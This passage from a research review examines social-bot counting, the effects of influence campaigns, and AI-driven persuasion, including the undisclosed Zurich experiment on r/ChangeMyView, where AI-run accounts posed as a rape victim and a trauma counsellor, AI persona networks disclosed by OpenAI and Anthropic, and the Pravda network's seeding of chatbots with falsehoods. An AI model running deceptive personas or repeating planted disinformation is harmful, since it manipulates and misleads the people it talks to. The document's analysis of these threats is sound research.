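Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that these problems invalidate the whole field. Their theoretical objection is that counting bots this way is circular, because researchers need to know roughly how common bots are before they can choose a sensible cut-off. For instance, Botometer's estimate of the probability that an account is automated assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. That figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and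 nobody had checked the results by hand.

Researchers also tested Botometer on accounts belonging to real people. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. It still classified 12% of Nobel laureates as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil then examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings. One study had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the measurement in 2019 with the same cut-off, Botometer flagged 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They inspected 109 of them and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including the account of a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

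Gallwitz and Kreil also obtained the list of flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and scientists. The other five were automated but harmless. They concluded that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, object to both the samples and the definitions. Teams often run politicians' accounts with special software, so members of Congress are a poor test. The 109 accounts were only 0.04% of those flagged, and they came from a different set of followers than the one in the original study. Gallwitz and Kreil also left out deleted or suspended accounts, some of which platforms may have removed for being bots. They counted a local party branch's account as human even though it automatically reposted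 material from Facebook. Botometer's definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts, so flagging the branch may not have been an error by that standard.

The reply refutes the claim that social bots don't exist. If the 109 accounts were a random sample, finding no bots among them would show, at 95% confidence, only that bots made up no more than 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300. Investigators have also identified malicious networks by other means, such as the Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department exposed in 2024. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms later removed many accounts that academic studies had flagged.

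Despite this reply, the headline figures remain doubtful. If a party branch that reposts its own news counts as a bot, then finding that 10% of accounts are bots doesn't show how many are trying to deceive people. In another study, of tweets about masks, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found that all 29 were human. Botometer's makers advise users to check a sample of accounts by hand and to try several cut-offs. Whichever side is right, an estimate based on a single cut-off and no manual checks deserves little trust.

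### How many bots are there now?

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. In 2022 Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam, a figure Elon Musk disputed while trying to buy the company (Nieman Lab, *How many bots are on Twitter?*, 2022). Musk's team used Botometer to argue that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, said this figure "doesn't mean anything" (Techdirt, *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*). The cut-off was arbitrary, and an automated account isn't necessarily spam.

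Bots can be a small share of accounts and still write a large share of posts. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites a September 2022 audit by the analytics company Similarweb, which estimated that bots made up under 5% of Twitter accounts but produced 20% to 30% of American content. At 5% of accounts, the average bot would have had to post about five to eight times as much as the average person, which is quite plausible.

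Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. These include accounts run by people using false identities and personal profiles for pets, so the estimates don't show how many accounts are bots. Meta also acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, but it catches many of these within minutes of their creation, so the total is a better measure of attempts to create fake accounts than of how many fake accounts users encounter.

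Estimates for particular debates vary much more. *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* classified 8.87% of accounts as bots, while *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classified 48% in an activist debate. The two studies covered different topics and used different detectors and cut-offs, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in the share of bots. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported an average of about 20% across seven global events, based on more than 200 million users. They note that this matches an estimate by Musk. But people who post about major events aren't typical of all users, so the match is weak evidence about the platform as a whole.

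*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that AI agents' activity on the web grew by nearly 8,000%. Web traffic figures like this one can't be used to count misinformation bots, because an agent that looks up a train timetable adds to the traffic without posting anything or pretending to be anyone.

Recent work on detection gives little reason to expect a reliable count of bots soon. *TBTrackerX* (2025) found coordinated reply bots on X that evaded detection because their replies fitted the conversation. TwiBot-22, the largest standard test collection, covers a million Twitter users, but some of its labels come from older detectors, as *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) explains. A new detector can therefore score well on it by repeating the older detectors' mistakes. Language models have also made detection harder, because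 bots that use them no longer repeat one another word for word.

Researchers have also lost access to much of the data they used. Twitter ended free access in 2023, Reddit restricted its own, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Without recent posts, researchers can't collect new examples of bots or check whether old detectors still work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as much more limited than earlier access, with opaque application processes. Platforms can see the devices, phone numbers and network addresses behind their accounts, so their own estimates may well be the best available. But platforms also have a commercial interest in low numbers, and no outsider has the data to check their estimates.

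## Do automated influence campaigns change what people believe, and what have language models added?

To find out whether people believe bots, researchers need to know who could have seen a campaign's posts and how those people's views changed afterwards. Counting the bots isn't enough to show this. The best study of this kind examines the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election.

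### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them how they had voted. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) collected everything that the accounts these people followed had posted or retweeted over eight months, and searched it for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

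They estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, usually because someone they followed had retweeted it. But most people received very few. About 15 people, or 1% of participants, accounted for 70% of the Russian posts, receiving more than 30,000 each over the eight months. In the last month of the campaign, participants' timelines contained an average of 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

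The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight election issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted.

This is reassuring only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to worry about. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion, the data rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not one as large as the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found when people switched to X's ranked feed.

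The result for votes is firmer. The best estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.78. If the true effect were at the top of that range, 0.78% of Twitter users would have switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so this would be roughly 0.16% of all voters and would change the gap between the candidates by twice that, or about 0.33 points. Trump won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, both of which Clinton needed, by more than 0.7 points each.

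### What the study could not detect

Nobody randomly assigned people to see Russian posts, so the results are correlations. The researchers also knew only which posts were available in people's timelines, not which ones people read. The study would have missed a severe effect on a few people, because if the posts had radicalised one user in a thousand, the sample would have contained only one or two of them.

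The study covers only Twitter, but the Russian effort also included Facebook posts and, according to US investigators, the theft and release of Democrats' emails. Journalists wrote about those emails for weeks, so the coverage could reach people who had never seen a fake account.

An influence operation can also have an effect when it is discovered. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated effort on TikTok to promote the winner, Călin Georgescu. Millions of people had to vote again, although the agencies' documents didn't show how many votes the effort had gained him.

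Some operators aim to create uncertainty and undermine trust in institutions rather than to persuade people of anything in particular. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) describe the growing use of disinformation for this purpose in *Misinformation as strategy*. Surveys about tariffs and border walls would not detect such effects.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics argue that the Russian campaign was typical, and that most people see little false content. Budak and colleagues complain that journalists quote large numbers without giving the total. For example, Facebook estimated that Russian posts had reached up to 126 million Americans, but those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the United States together had 776 million views, only 0.04% of all views.

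Estimates of exposure to misinformation depend on what is counted. Untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake news sites made up about 0.1% of what Americans consumed across all media, including television. But Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

Budak and colleagues attribute much of the exposure that does occur to people seeking the material out. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites and didn't consume noticeably less fringe material overall. Politicians and television spread false claims to far more people than fringe accounts do.

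Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply this reasoning to generative AI. They argue that producing more misinformation will have little effect because the internet already contains more than anyone wants to read, and that making it more convincing will also have little effect because most people rarely see it. If 98 of every 100 news items that people read are reliable, misinformation would have to become 49 times as appealing, relative to reliable news, for people to read equal amounts of both. They put the necessary increase at between 20 and 100 times. However, misinformation could do a lot of damage without matching reliable news, for example by growing from 2% to 4% of what people read.

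Both groups of sceptics limit their claims because their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with a competitive press. Countries other than the United States received only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false content in 2020, so exposure there may well be higher. Budak and colleagues also want platforms held accountable for exposing small groups to the most extreme material, because they think the risk of violence is greatest in those groups.

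### Is misinformation a cause or a symptom?

In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) reply that misinformation is common enough to matter under a reasonably broad definition, and that it does affect what people believe and do.

A study of vaccine content on Facebook shows that the measured effect of misinformation depends heavily on how it is defined. In 2024 Jennifer Allen and two co-authors combined experiments on how much different stories put people off vaccination with data on how many people had seen each story in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view. But accurate stories with misleading headlines, some from reputable newspapers, reached so many more people that Allen's team estimated the total effect of unflagged stories at 46 times that of flagged ones. Both sceptics and their critics can cite the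 study, because it found a small effect from fake news and a large one from misleading content.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, concede that false stories shape the details of what people believe, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but doubt that these stories cause people to refuse vaccines. In their view, distrust of institutions leads people both to believe such stories and to refuse vaccines. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that distrust makes people receptive to misinformation, which then deepens their distrust.

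Experiments support part of each position. In a 2021 study by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, showing people false claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share who would definitely accept one by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. Since the researchers chose at random who saw the claims, existing distrust alone can't explain the difference. But because they put the claims in front of people and measured intentions straight afterwards, we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have come across such claims by themselves, or whether participants would have declined a vaccine months later.

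### What language models change

Language models make propaganda much cheaper to write. The Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write its posts, whereas a model can produce a hundred-word reply for well under a cent. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russian propaganda that began using an OpenAI model in 2023. The site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as credible and persuasive as its earlier ones.

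Language models also write fluently, even in languages the operator barely speaks. In a 2024 experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of Americans who had not read a set of foreign propaganda articles agreed with their main claims. Agreement rose to 47% among those who read the originals and 44% among those who read versions by GPT-3, a 2020 model that writes far worse than current ones.

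A model can also give each account its own history and way of speaking, and it can respond to objections. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model was arguing for the truth and had good evidence available, so an operator promoting a falsehood might be less persuasive.

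### Coordinated personas and faked consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that these abilities will combine into something new, which they call a malicious AI swarm. In their definition, a swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. The accounts could join a community, take part in its ordinary conversations for months and gradually shift those conversations. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that people respond to.

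The main danger, in their view, is faked consensus. A crowd's judgement can be better than an expert's because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 people estimate a number, and each is typically 20 too high or too low. Their average will typically be off by only about 2. If 30 of the 100 are personas that all guess 30 too high, they push the average up by 9, and the real people's mistakes don't cancel out that shift. People who trust the crowd then repeat its answer, which makes the false consensus look stronger.

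Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. The examples they cite so far are more modest and don't require a swarm. Deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and invented news outlets publish AI-written articles. In an earlier draft, Schroeder and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering swarm accounts in the near term. The argument that swarms would succeed where the Internet Research Agency failed is also a forecast, based on the assumption that the agency's main problem was the cost and slowness of human labour. If its problem was that few people outside the Republican base saw its posts, cheaper labour would solve only part of it.

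They propose several defences:

- Platforms would continuously look for accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be independent, and outsiders would audit the results. This avoids having anyone rule on what is true.
- Users could turn on a filter that labels or hides posts that probably come from a swarm.
- Accounts could prove that a person runs them without revealing who that person is.
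- Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread, and would discount fake engagement when they rank posts.
- An international network of researchers and civil-society groups would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

Each of these measures has drawbacks. Genuine protests also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector could silence them. Many people have no identity documents, and dissidents may be in danger if they have to show theirs. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest letting clearly labelled AI accounts answer false claims, but they are most wary of this idea because a government could use such accounts to drown out its critics. They expect operators to adapt to every defence and hope mainly to make manipulation more expensive. Discounting fake engagement seems the most promising measure, because it deals directly with how a campaign gets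 attention.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers ran the closest thing to a field test of persuasive AI personas on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, even partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone. An extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the results.

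The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The first came from a model that saw only the post, the second from a model that also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, and the third from a model that the researchers had trained on the forum's past successful replies.

| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
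| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had a profile of the author | 18.0% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The profile made very little difference, which is consistent with the experiments on personalised messages. With or without a profile, the AI had a higher success rate than at least 96% of the forum's most successful human debaters. The AI trained on past replies had a higher success rate than only about three quarters of them. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suggested that a machine had written any of the replies.

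The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, and people chose which posts to answer. The researchers also excluded more than half of the posts, which had since been deleted, leaving 478. These deletions probably don't account for the result. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, and the three groups were of similar size, the average for the AI replies would still be about 6.6%.

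A more serious problem is that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Some of their success may have come from invented experience rather than better arguments. A real influence operation would lie as well, so the false identities make the experiment more realistic but less useful as a test of reasoning. Users also lose nothing by awarding a delta, and the researchers didn't check whether they still held their new opinions a week later.

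The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. It had broken their rule against AI-generated comments, and they objected that the researchers had manipulated people without consent. Notebookcheck reported that they also accused the team of switching to personalised arguments that the university's ethics commission hadn't approved. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harm.

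The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later announced an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were talking to people. That loss of trust was a side effect of the experiment and could easily outlast any change of opinion.

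### Campaigns that companies have caught

Real campaigns have mostly struggled to find an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, meaning that real communities had barely picked up their posts. That August it closed accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the US election. Most of the posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments. The 2026 campaign against American data centres also struggled to find an audience.

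A commercial operation that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 came closer to what Schroeder and colleagues predict. It used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 personas for several clients, both to write their content and to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred lasting relationships to sudden popularity. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside bots that build relationships with people as entirely speculative.

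These disclosures probably understate the problem. Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and an operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers never appears in an AI company's records. Likes and shares also measure attention rather than belief. The companies have some incentive to describe misuse of their products as ineffective, although they also get credit for catching it.

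There are individual cases of AI being used to try to influence elections, but no clear sign that it has changed a result. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites this case, along with research by the Alan Turing Institute that found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results that year. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI.

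The American midterm elections of November 2026 are too recent for a study of influence campaigns' effects like that of Eady and colleagues, which appeared six years after the vote it examined. Before the midterms, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), in which one of the brief's authors discusses it, notes that millions of people now get election information from chatbots. X's suspension of 13,000 accounts in October shows that suspected foreign operators were active in the weeks before the vote, but not that they influenced anyone.

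### Persuasion without an audience

Laboratory studies find much larger effects than real campaigns do, mainly because researchers pay people to read or listen. A campaign's average effect on a population is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on those people. In Hackenburg's experiments, a conversation with a model moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. If an operator got 1% of voters to have such a conversation, the average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.08 points.

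Legitimate campaigns also struggle to influence people, even with far more money. Candidates and their supporters spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 US presidential race, according to Simon and Altay. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout.

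The Zurich accounts avoided the problem by posting where people had asked for an argument. Such places are rare, but an argument there can also influence people who read it without replying, and the experiment didn't count them. A campaign could also target a small group, since reaching a few thousand people might be enough in a close local election or in a profession whose members all use the same forum. The studies of national opinion provide little evidence about such cases.

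### Sites written for chatbots

A propagandist who struggles to attract readers can instead influence a source that people already consult, such as a chatbot. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes the same articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest that their real audience is the software that gathers text for language models. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". A model could learn from the articles during training, or a chatbot could find them when it searches for an answer to a question.

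Studies disagree about how much the Pravda network influences chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots a broader set of questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable.

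The questions asked may explain much of the difference. Alyukov's team found that chatbots mostly cited the network when asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets hadn't covered, so they had little else to find. A chatbot is unlikely to draw on Pravda when someone asks a general question about the war in Ukraine, but it is more likely to confirm one of the network's rumours when someone who has already heard it asks whether it is true.

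## Can feeds be redesigned to do less harm, and at what cost?

Companies are more to blame for the harm their feeds do if they could run less harmful ones. Lawmakers have often proposed chronological feeds as the alternative. *Better Feeds*, a Georgetown University policy report (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), calls this a "false choice", because a platform can keep personalised ranking and change what it ranks by.

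### What else could a feed rank by?

Chronological order is the simplest alternative, since it needs no predictions, but it rewards spam-like behaviour, as Moehring and colleagues point out. An account that posts 20 times a day gets 20 times as many places in its followers' feeds as one that posts once. Chronological order also can't work on a platform where people don't follow accounts. On Facebook in 2020, it reduced incivility but increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

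A platform can also rank by what people say they value. It asks a small sample of users whether a post they just saw was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. In the earlier example with X's August weights, the garden photograph scored 0.10 and the insult 0.225. Suppose 60% of similar users would say the photograph was worth their time and 20% would say so of the insult. If the prediction has a weight of s, the photograph ranks above the insult when 0.10 + 0.6s > 0.225 + 0.2s, which is true when s is above about 0.31.

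The main difficulty is that few people answer surveys, so the model has much less data to learn from than it gets from likes, and the people who answer may differ from other users. Their answers may also favour politically one-sided posts, as they did when Milli and her co-authors re-ranked people's tweets.

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, which ranks corrections rather than posts. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. The software learns from the pattern of ratings which raters tend to disagree, without anyone labelling them left or right. It fits this formula:

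predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term uses the same arithmetic as the Netflix contest. It accounts for the support a note gets from people who share its viewpoint, so the "helpfulness" term reflects only the remaining support. X shows a note publicly if its helpfulness is high enough.

Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and the rest are on the right. Every left-wing rater and no right-wing rater finds note 1 helpful, while 70% of each side find note 2 helpful. On a simple count of votes, note 1 wins by 80% to 70%. If we instead give left-wing raters a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters −1, and leave out the averages, note 1 has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for right-wing raters. Note 2 has a helpfulness of 0.7 and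 a viewpoint of 0, so it ranks higher on helpfulness.

The method makes it hard for one side to take over the system by recruiting more raters. But if the two sides disagree about a false claim, an accurate note on it may never appear. Collecting ratings also takes time. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that the introduction of Community Notes hadn't significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes arrived too late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that once a note appeared, it cut further reposts by almost half.

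Platforms can use the same idea to rank ordinary posts and comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leaked document that describes how Meta used approval from different groups as a signal for ranking comments.

User controls let each person decide what their feed shows. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to offer several recommenders, including at least one designed for users' long-term benefit, and to let people choose which kinds of posts to see or block. However, most people keep the default settings, as most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had done on X. The default therefore matters more than the number of options, particularly for children.

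### Lowering and raising hostile posts on X

Another approach is to move hostile posts down the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed as it loaded. A language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

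The team's earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments. Participants in both had an ordinary feed for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of about half of the 727 people in the first experiment. In the second, it added hostile posts to the feeds of about half of the 529 people, choosing posts that matched the reader's own politics.

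| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite treatments produced opposite effects of similar size, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) while reading. Those differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

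This result does not necessarily conflict with the Meta experiments, which found no effect on polarisation. Those experiments removed the ranking or showed people less from all like-minded sources, which changed many things at once, while Piccardi and his co-authors changed only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility.

Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the two-point improvement with about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison makes a small effect sound large. The national change has lasted, but the researchers measured the improvement only a day after the experiment ended.

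### Five rankings on three platforms for six months

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer and larger test. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups, selected three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five, or the platform's usual ranking, to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans. The new rankings worked as follows:

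- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Perspective, a set of Google classifiers. The scores were for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started with the same average, then subtracted half of a score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and half of a score for toxicity, such as insults and threats.
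- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

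The first two rankings can order the same posts differently. Suppose a heartfelt post that blames immigrants for crime scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, while a duller post scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the heartfelt post first, by 0.6 to 0.5. The other ranking subtracts half of the divisiveness and toxicity scores, which leaves the heartfelt post with 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and puts the duller post first with 0.45.

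The next table compares the results for each ranking with those for the platforms' own. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and a negative figure for experience means people reported worse experiences. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
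| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |

Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.05. This would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 49th percentile. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The change in this gap alone was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards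 their own party, which not everyone would count as progress.

Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation. The effect looks smaller when measured in standard deviations. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the 42 years to 2020, or 0.026 a year, so a fall of 0.027 would reverse about one year's rise. By both measures the effect is small but probably real, and it lasted for months in ordinary use.

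Only Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic and Add News reduced polarisation significantly on their own. But the differences between the five rankings are small compared with their margins of error, so the table can't show which is best. The weak result for Diverse Approval also isn't a fair test of the principle behind Community Notes, which uses ratings by real people who disagree. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's guesses about what the two sides would like, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked those guesses.

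People reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, on an index that covers, for example, whether they had made a meaningful connection or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this. Both showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often upsetting. The researchers found no effect on well-being (interval about −0.04 to 0.03), empathy between groups or support for political violence. Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

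For all five rankings combined, the researchers report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures may contain an error, because they are almost identical to the results for the two Uprank rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate results gives smaller changes in the same directions, with daily use falling by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit and rising by 0.13 on X.

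### When removing toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering toxic content out of people's feeds worsened their mental health. The study used a browser extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse in the group with filtered feeds than in the control group (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

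For half of the control group, the extension hid about the same number of posts at random, which had no effect on mental health. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular, rather than from losing posts in general. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers think the filter made people lonelier because hostile posts are often part of conversations among friends and political allies. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and almost disappeared for people who mainly used Reddit, where conversations tend to be among strangers. Someone whose friends are arguing about an election may prefer to see the argument, even if it is unpleasant.

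There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the analysis, although dropout was no higher in one group than in the other. The harm is also surprisingly large, at more than twice the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook for six weeks. Stray and colleagues, whose team included some of the same researchers, found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down for months. But they asked about good moods rather than symptoms, and people could still find the posts by scrolling. The results don't contradict Piccardi and colleagues' finding on anger, since a person can be calmer while reading and lonelier afterwards.

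If the result holds up, it counts against hiding toxic posts more than against ranking them lower. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling such posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than those from influencers. They also stress that toxic posts can harm people other than the reader, for instance by encouraging hate crimes.

### How sleep reminders increased late-night use

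A redesign can also fail because the recommender learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign run by one of China's largest short-video platforms in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

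Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the reminders, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Each person had received at most one boosted video, out of about 400 recommendations a day. The researchers explain the result as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrities and related entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it got little evidence that would correct the mistake.
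2. The campaign added a bonus to the score of the reminder videos, which pushed one of them into the feed in place of something else.
3. Users watched it, perhaps because they liked the celebrity.
4. The recommender recorded this as a sign of interest. It had no way to recognise that the video's purpose was to make people stop watching.
5. When the platform next updated the recommender, it began to show these users more videos of the kinds that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games and anime.
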